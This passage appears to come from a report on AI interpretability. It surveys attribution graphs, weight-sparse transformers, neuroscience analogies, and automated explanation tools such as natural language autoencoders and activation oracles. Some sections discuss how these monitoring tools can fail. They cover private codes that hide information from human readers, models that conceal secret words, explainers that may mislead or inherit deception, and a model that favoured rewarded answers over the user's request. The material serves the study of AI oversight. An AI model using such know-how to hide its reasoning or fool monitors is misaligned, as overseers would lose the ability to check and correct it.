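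Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and many of the prompts were short and simple, which limits the figure's use as a measure of progress in interpretability. The figure also covers a single model, so it does not show whether the share falls as models become more capable.

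Part of the difficulty was the labour of grouping and labelling the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that a small OpenAI model can now do this usefully, though the test covered one model and a few simple tasks.

### Training a network to be readable

All of these methods try to untangle a network after training. Developers could instead train a network that is less tangled to begin with. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing almost all of a model's parameters to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

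The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. At the end of the text, the model copies the second neuron's value from the position where the first was active. The model could still do a task when the researchers disabled everything outside that task's circuit, but it did much worse when they disabled only the circuit.

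Gao and colleagues put the explanation to a harder test with a circuit for nested lists. The model had to decide whether to close one bracket or two, and the circuit estimated the nesting depth by averaging over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model answer wrongly. It did, and the same trick fooled ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody had made readable.

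When the researchers made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero parameters fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret, contrary to the growth claim. However, they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and explaining three circuits took a researcher about a day each.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Barbiero and colleagues reported no loss of performance from their constraints, so how much a developer gives up evidently depends on the kind of readability they want.

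Gao and colleagues therefore propose using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other mark. To save computing power, they suggest building a sparse counterpart for one important subject, such as deception, instead of for everything a model does. This makes sense only if the completeness assumption is false. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex things that have no simple description, in which case sparsity would not help.

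*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) works at a finer level, examining what each parameter does. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model of 70 million parameters. The paper presents sparse models as a place to develop such methods now. Applying them to ordinary models will require a way to split those models' parameters into similarly meaningful pieces, which researchers are still looking for.

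## Neuroscience as evidence: the worm, the fly and the microprocessor

One pessimistic argument about interpretability is based on the record of neuroscience. Neuroscientists have had many decades, large budgets and some very small brains to study, yet they still cannot explain most behaviour from the wiring between neurons. A superhuman AI system would be far larger than a worm's brain and perhaps stranger, so pessimists conclude that trying to interpret one is hopeless.

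That conclusion follows only if the obstacles that slowed neuroscience also apply to artificial networks. These obstacles are easiest to see in a worm whose wiring biologists have known since 1986, the fruit fly, the mouse, and a computer chip that two researchers studied as if it were a brain.

### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The biologist Sydney Brenner chose it in the 1960s because it was easy to breed, suited to genetics, and small enough for his group in Cambridge to map every connection between its neurons. Biologists now call such a map a connectome. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how the group cut worms into thousands of extremely thin sections, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens. The map took 15 years to make and covers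 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another. It also includes about 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between neurons, and 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles.

The map made some behaviour predictable. One set of motor neurons had the right structure to drive the body forwards, another had the opposite orientation and would drive it backwards, and a few command neurons selected between them. Brenner's colleagues confirmed these roles by killing each class of cell with a laser. They also traced how touch-sensitive neurons in the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement and those in the head to the one for backward movement, so that the worm moves away from whatever touches it. After the researchers killed these touch-sensitive neurons, the worm no longer reacted to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair.

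Most other behaviour depends on the nerve ring, the closest thing the worm has to a brain, and there the map showed no clear circuits. According to Emmons, the neurons are so heavily interconnected that almost any one of them is linked to almost any other in a few steps. The worm uses this network to find food, avoid harm and choose between activities it cannot do at the same time. Later research found that it locates food partly by alternating runs and turns, and that it turns less often when conditions are improving. An observer can therefore predict its general course but not when it will next turn.

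The map also lacked essential information about whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, which electron micrographs don't show. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms in which light could activate a single neuron while a fluorescent protein revealed the activity of the others. In 113 worms, they activated head neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

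They then compared the responses with a simulation based on the connectome. Their measure of agreement, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average response every time. The simulation scored below 0. For many directly connected pairs, activating one neuron had no detectable effect on the other. The simulation predicted poorly partly because worm neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signalling, the connectome predicted the responses better, though still poorly.

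*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* reports a much better result. Its model allows only the connections found in the connectome, but learns their strengths from recordings. Responses vary from one measurement to the next, which limits how well any model can predict them. The model reached 92% of that limit on worms that were not in its training data. Performance fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the connectome, and adding extra connections did not help. Randi and colleagues had also tried fitting the strengths, with less success, so it is still unclear how much the wireless signals matter. But the wiring evidently does constrain what the worm's neurons do, once the connection strengths have been measured.

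This makes the worm a weaker precedent than it first appears. Neuroscientists needed almost four decades to get from the map of the worm's connections to a good estimate of their strengths, whereas interpretability researchers have every weight in a network from the start. The fitted model of the worm is little more than a table of weights, and does not explain how the worm decides to leave a patch of food. Worm research has only recently reached the point where interpretability starts, so its slow progress so far is little evidence of how hard the remaining work will be.

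Simulations of the worm have had the same problem with missing data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2005 project that used machine learning to estimate unmeasured values, and a community project, OpenWorm, that began around 2011 and ran into the same gaps. More recent simulations, which include the worm's body and surroundings, reproduce basic behaviours. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) reproduces the seemingly random switching between forward and backward movement. Its published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, states that relatively little is known about how the neurons between the senses and the muscles make decisions together.

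Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, consider the existing datasets too small to model the whole worm, and point out that the wiring, gene activity and recordings came from different animals. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, found that some neurons change what they encode depending on the animal's state. A label that is correct for a neuron in one state may therefore be wrong in another, and more data alone would not remove this difficulty. The same could happen with labels for parts of an AI system.

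The claim that neuroscientists have spent decades on this problem also needs qualifying. Neuroscience as a whole is old and well funded, but the attempt to explain an entire nervous system from its wiring has been small and is mostly recent. When Brenner's colleague John White presented the worm's wiring at a conference in 1983, he felt that the talk "went down like a lead balloon". According to Emmons, the first connectome took so much work that nobody attempted another for years, and 26 years passed before the next study of its kind. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains.

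### A whole fly brain and a piece of a mouse's

In 2024 researchers published a connectome of an entire adult fruit fly brain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the whole brain have successfully predicted how neurons respond and what circuits do in behaviours such as feeding and grooming.

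A model of the fly's visual system shows how researchers can make such predictions without measuring the strength of every connection. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a simulated network based on the connections among tens of thousands of neurons involved in detecting motion. The properties of the individual neurons and synapses were unknown, so the researchers estimated them by training the network to detect motion, much as engineers train an AI system. Many of the simulated neurons then behaved like their real counterparts, in agreement with measurements from 26 studies. The model leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and motion detection is only one of the visual system's tasks.

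This is good evidence against the premise that wiring explains very little. However, the researchers had to know what the circuit was for. Biologists already knew that these neurons detect motion, but the overseers of a superhuman system may still be trying to find out what some part of it is for.

Mammals are much further from this stage. In 2025 researchers published the connectome of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain's volume. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes this as something people had long thought impossible. The whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and current methods can record roughly a million of them at once. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging the whole brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the computer's tracing another $7–21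 billion. Models of the mouse cortex are still proofs of concept and rely on algorithms to guess much of the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem.

The tools are improving quickly, though. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. So tools can catch up with what they study, contrary to a strict version of the lag claim. But mouse brains stay the same size while microscopes improve, whereas AI systems keep growing while interpretability tools improve.

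Zanichelli and colleagues define a brain emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes, to a chosen level of detail, as well as its outputs. If researchers emulated a mouse brain, they could inspect it at will, change any part of it and run it again, but they would still have to explain how it worked. Copying an AI system's file already gives an exact emulation of it, so the more relevant question is whether this kind of access leads to understanding. Neuroscience has one direct test of this.

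### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists buying a large number of identical radios, shooting them with metal particles, and recording which damaged components went with which faults. He argued that they could fill a long catalogue this way and still not understand radios.

A radio is much simpler than a brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, repeated the exercise with a computer chip. They chose the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that tracked all 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to run the opening seconds of three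 games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

A chip is a good test case because engineers know what a correct explanation of it looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A useful method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

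Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists do when they study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Disabling any of the rest made no difference. The 186 perform basic operations, such as steps in an addition, that only one of the games happened to need as it started. Someone who did not know how chips work might wrongly conclude that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong, but the rules of that game are stored in its cartridge, not in the chip.

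Their other methods also produced orderly results without revealing the design.

| Method | What it found | Why that was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by how they connect | Several apparent types with different roles | The chip has one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not show how it computes |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned transistors that they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness |
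| Look for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination across a group of 64 | Recordings from brains show the same pattern, and it does not identify any operation |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers in Pitfall |
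| Compress all the activity into six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The matches are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists would not understand a chip with these methods, but not that they could never understand one. They suggest controlling exactly which instructions the chip runs, so that an experiment isolates one operation. They also think better theories would help, because someone who knew that chips contain adders could have searched for one. The researchers who deciphered the modular-arithmetic network had this kind of help.

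*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* discusses the study as an example of how hard it is to infer the processes behind behaviour from the machinery alone. The study should worry interpretability researchers more than anything else in neuroscience's record. The chip was small, free of noise and designed by people, and the simulation provided complete data, so neither missing measurements nor alien concepts can explain the failure. Interpretability researchers also use related methods, such as switching off components, looking for the inputs that make a neuron active, and using dictionaries to break activity down into patterns. A pattern that follows the chip's clock, like a successful probe, shows that information is present but not what the system does with it.

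However, interpretability researchers also write inputs that isolate one operation, and replace one internal state with another to check whether the output changes as predicted, which Jonas and Kording did not do with the chip. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Texas's capital to California's. This showed what information the features carried, whereas switching off the Texas features would have shown only that they mattered, as with the 186 transistors.

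### What full access has achieved so far

Chris Olah set out the advantages of studying artificial networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Although he says he knows little about neuroscience, he thinks his own job is much easier than a neuroscientist's:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return to exactly the same neurons later.
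- They have the strength of every connection as well as the wiring.
- Image networks reuse the same weights across a picture, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.
- Researchers can start with random noise and adjust it until it strongly activates a neuron. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron probably detects more than fur or an ear.
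- They can switch off any neuron, set it to any value or edit a single connection.
- Researchers in different places can study the same network and build on one another's findings.

Jonas and Kording suggest, following Lazebnik, that people understand part of a system when they can describe it well enough to replace it with an artificial one. Olah cites a 2021 study that meets this demanding standard, in which researchers rewrote a large part of an image network from scratch and inserted their version into the original. None of the methods in the table achieved that level of understanding for any part of the chip.

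Sceptics reply that full access has not yet led to full understanding of any large model. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that the code is much easier to understand than the weights, and suspect that the rules by which brains develop and learn are likewise easier to understand than the resulting brains. Studying the learning rules rather than the trained result may be a good strategy for science in general, but it would not help an overseer much. The same code, trained on different data, could produce an honest system or a deceptive one, and the overseer could not tell from the code which one is running.

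The results from large models support the sceptics up to a point. Lindsey and colleagues had access to every weight, but were satisfied with their explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is still considerably more than anyone could explain in 2017, when Jonas and Kording described artificial networks more complex than image classifiers as "completely opaque". *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) says that a biologist could not understand a radio in 2002 and a neuroscientist could not understand a microprocessor in 2017, but answers "Maybe?" to whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot.

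The same essay describes a talk that Olah gave at a neuroscience conference in 2026. He said that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if people cannot understand the models, they probably cannot understand brains either. Jonas and Kording similarly wrote in 2017 that the difficulty of understanding artificial networks might be a bad sign for neuroscience. Both inferences go from the easier case, artificial networks, to the harder one, brains. The pessimistic argument instead goes from failure on brains to failure on artificial networks, which is a weak inference unless something else makes the networks harder to understand than brains.

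Language models are harder to study than worms and flies in some ways. Even in 2021, the largest had thousands of times as many parameters as a fly has synapses. They also change much faster than animals. Findings about *C. elegans* have accumulated for half a century because the worm has stayed the same, and some of them hold for other species. For example, a parasitic worm a hundred times longer has corresponding sets of motor neurons. The advantage Olah cites, that researchers can all study the same network, holds for InceptionV1, a public network from 2014, but companies replace their most capable models within months and seldom publish the weights. How much of what researchers learn about one model applies to the next depends partly on whether different networks learn the same concepts.

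Biologists can also guess what a circuit might be for, because they know that an animal has to eat, escape and reproduce. Nobody has a comparable list for a system that does things no brain has done. The comparison with neuroscience bears on the comprehension claim only by showing that researchers would lack this help. Nothing they have found in the worm, the fly or the chip was beyond human understanding.

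The analogy is therefore a reason for more caution about interpretability's methods, but it doesn't make interpretability's failure seem likely. Most of the delay in neuroscience came from collecting measurements that researchers can read directly from an artificial network. The microprocessor example shows that a method can produce tidy, repeatable results from complete data and still explain almost nothing, so researchers should test their methods on systems whose workings they already know. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) recommends the same for neuroscience and proposes artificial networks as the test systems.

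Biologists could predict which way a worm would move when touched, and abolish the response by killing a few cells, without understanding the nerve ring. If a dangerous behaviour in an AI system, such as deception, depends on a similarly compact circuit, overseers could detect it without understanding much else, and the completeness assumption would be false. If the behaviour is instead spread across components that the system uses for everything, as the worm's choices about food and danger seem to be, a partial map might miss it.

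## Language models that explain language models

Explaining a network by hand takes much skilled labour, even when its developers built it to be readable. In automated interpretability, AI models write explanations of other models and help to test those explanations. If this succeeds, the tools will improve whenever the models do, and the lag claim will be much weaker. But people will then depend on machine-written explanations and will need a way to tell whether they are true.

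### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the passages that activated it most strongly, along with its activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". GPT-4 was then given only that explanation and some other text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

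OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer. Scores rose slowly as the model writing the explanations became more capable, although GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores fell sharply as the model being explained got larger.

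The growth claim predicts that a fixed method will explain less and less as models grow. But superposition makes a single neuron a poor unit to explain. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average score was 0.718, though some of the gain was inevitable because the search optimised that score. The low scores for neurons therefore reflect the choice of unit as well as the difficulty of the model.

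Even explanations with high scores were often inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, a level that only about 0.6% of neurons reached. These neurons were active on 64% of the phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only half of the phrases that activated the neurons.

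A wrong explanation can score well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 explains it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages exposes the mistake. Huang and colleagues also replaced the neurons' values while GPT-2 completed sentences such as "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts named in their explanations to the model's output.

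Later researchers made the procedure much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for roughly $21,000. They generated 25 candidate descriptions at a time and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. On neurons that a person had also described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. Another successor, MAIA, designs its own experiments on image models, such as editing a picture and checking whether a neuron still responds.

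### From an activation to English and back

A catalogue of neurons does not tell anyone what a model is representing at a particular moment, since thousands of neurons are active at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to describe a whole activation in ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses three copies of a language model:

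- The target model stays fixed. As it reads a text, it supplies the activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
- The verbalizer receives that activation in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The reconstructor never receives the activation. It reads the paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original numbers.

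The distance between the original and the reconstruction trains both of the other copies. The reconstructor adjusts its parameters to reduce the error directly, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning more reward for text that leads to a closer reconstruction. Nobody has to know what the activation means, so the method needs no labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

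FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction, *h̄* the average activation, and E means the average over many examples. If guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

A plain copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8, with roughly equal gains each time the number of training steps doubled.

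The explanations helped researchers work out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They doubt that they would have known what to look for with a narrower tool.

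Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models. The NLA for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of five tests of whether the explanations contained useful information. The training budgets differed, so neither result provides much evidence about the growth claim.

Training and using an NLA both take a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took 16 high-end graphics processors a day and a half. Once trained, the NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Reading a whole transcript of 10,000 tokens would mean generating some five million tokens of explanation, so researchers must choose which parts to read. The verbalizer is a copy of the target, so running it takes more computation as the target grows.

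In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) averaged the activations over a stretch of text and explained the average, to reduce the number of explanations needed. This worked better than explaining single activations for revealing that a model had made up a whole passage, since every token of the passage carried some sign of the fabrication, but worse for revealing a secret word, which was readable mainly at one position.

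### Looking for a private code

The training objective doesn't require the explanations to be readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop their own code, in which paragraph order or an odd word choice carried information that no human reader would notice. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers now start from readable summaries and also penalise the verbalizer for drifting far from its initial style.

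To check for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reordered the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes would have disrupted any code that relied on exact wording or order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but condensing also removes ordinary information. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model rewrite explanations from a released NLA and found little effect on reconstruction.

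Private codes did appear in a simpler setting. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small verbalizers and reconstructors on stories made by filling in a template, so the correct content was always known. In all five standard runs, the pair came to rely on false wording, as two spies might agree that "rain" means "Tuesday". When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer, the false wording lost most of its effect, while true statements remained useful. The same substitution could be a routine check on larger systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a code would probably emerge in their own NLAs if they trained them hard enough.

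### Fluent explanations with false details

The more immediate problem is confabulation. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such errors, which did not become less frequent during training. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Anthropic's public account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says the company's researchers read explanations for themes and try to confirm what they find by other means.

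In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) obtained a less favourable result. When they repeated the training on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One AI judge compared each claim with the source text. Another was given only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

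| Model explained | Correct continuation chosen | Claims that the text did not support or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can evidently be very informative even when most of its claims are unsupported. The measure may be somewhat harsh, since it could count as unsupported a correct report of something the model had only guessed. The larger models had fewer unsupported claims, the opposite of what the growth claim would suggest, but four models from three companies are too few to establish a trend.

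Dingeto's audit of a released NLA for a Qwen model helps explain the pattern. Changing a specific claim to a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses content that matters. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic. Many of the details were probably never in the activation, so the verbalizer had to make them up to write anything specific, and doing so would not have made the reconstruction worse.

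One remedy is to penalise false claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which an AI judge compared explanations with the source text and rewarded accuracy. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When the judge was active throughout training, however, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The remedy also works only for claims that the judge can check against the text, such as quotations, and not for claims about whether a model was planning something.

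### Putting questions to an activation

An NLA describes whatever its training has made prominent, which may not be what an investigator wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations and answers a question about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. Some examples asked about hidden instructions given to the target model, others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations.

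The researchers then tested the oracles on models that concealed information, including some that gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these models. They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On all four kinds of task tested, the oracles matched or beat earlier interpretability methods, and on three they also matched or beat methods that only converse with the target model. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

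The oracles often answer wrongly, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they answer even when they have little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. The question also helps the oracle make a plausible guess. If researchers had asked whether Claude thought its user was Russian, an oracle might have said yes without reading anything from the activation. An unprompted mention of Russian is harder to dismiss as a guess.

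An oracle can also score well without revealing anything about how the target model interpreted the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by training models on facts about fictional people and then giving the models only the people's names. Oracles for the open models identified details such as a person's favourite food about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training, so they recovered at least a little information that was not in the text.

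In agentic interpretability, the model under study explains itself in conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a multi-turn process in which the model tracks what its user understands and actively helps the user understand the model. The paper's hypothetical example is a language model with AlphaZero's skill that teaches a chess player one of its concepts. It would work out that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, set puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and answer questions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had to learn from moves alone, without explanations.

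This approach is the most direct answer to the comprehension claim, because it aims to teach people the concepts they lack instead of translating everything into concepts they already have. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They think methods that inspect a model without its help may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also warn that even a cooperative model often cannot explain its own behaviour, just as fluent speakers often cannot state the grammar of their language.

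### Too weak to understand or too strong to trust

Overseers would like an explainer model that is weak enough for them to check thoroughly and that could not carry out a sophisticated deception, but such a model may fail to understand a stronger target. A model capable enough to understand the target may also be capable enough to mislead people, and it may share the target's faults if the two were trained similarly.

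This dilemma is worse the more ability an explanation requires. A larger model has more neurons and features, but each one may be no harder to describe. Choi and colleagues trained an explainer with 8 billion parameters, the same size as its target, and it described neurons better than the commercial model GPT-4o-mini. So for everyday concepts, an explainer may need only a fixed minimum of ability. That is less plausible for new concepts. A model that played chess like a beginner might report that one of AlphaZero's activations concerned a bishop, but be unable to explain why the bishop should go to g5 before retreating to e3.

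An NLA falls on the other side of the dilemma, since its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, and this has a real advantage. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small Qwen model to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. The activations held information that the model could not report when asked, and the verbalizer put some of it into words.

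Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such a verbalizer may be honest even when its target is not, because training rewards it for conveying the activation and not for pleasing anyone. The argument is stronger against lies than against omissions. An FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and a fact that matters greatly to an overseer may account for very little of the variance, so a verbalizer could omit it and lose almost no reward. Some information may also be impossible for a model to put into words.

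Shared faults are also a practical concern. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles trained on activations from an ordinary model with otherwise identical oracles trained on activations from a model taught to keep a word secret, and reports blind spots for particular concepts. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this risk by training their oracles on the original model and using them on altered versions, so the oracles never learned to keep the secrets. This helps only if the fault arises in later training, because an oracle built from an already deceptive model might inherit the deception.

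Evan Hubinger suggested in 2019 that AI could amplify the person doing the interpreting, which offers a way to work up from weak explainers to strong ones. People would first check a modest explainer that they could test thoroughly. They would then use it to help check a slightly stronger one, and so on until they reached the system they were worried about, so no explainer would have to understand anything far beyond its own level.

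Errors accumulate in such a chain. If each step had a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a chain of ten would be sound only about 60% of the time. Faults that every model picks up from similar training data would not be independent, and could pass through a chain of any length. Each step would also require a weaker model to explain a stronger one. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain a much weaker model, which is easier, so their results give little idea of how well the steps would work.

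### Prediction and intervention as tests

When people cannot check an explanation directly, one way to test it is to see whether it helps them predict what the model will do in new cases. Kim and colleagues propose this test for concepts that people have never had, since a learner's predictions can be compared with the model's behaviour even if nobody can define the concept. So far, NLAs have done badly on a demanding version of the test. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no more helpful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

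Intervening on the model, for example by steering it, is a stricter test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the "grab it" rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. The explanation of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". They edited it to mention "mouse" instead, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two resulting activations. Steering worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house", though some were garbled.

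Critics could object that the edit simply pushed the word "mouse" into the output. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention any particular answer.

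Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading. The steering direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted as it would to a new instruction in the prompt. They conclude that the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The weaker reading may be enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether a reward is influencing the model.

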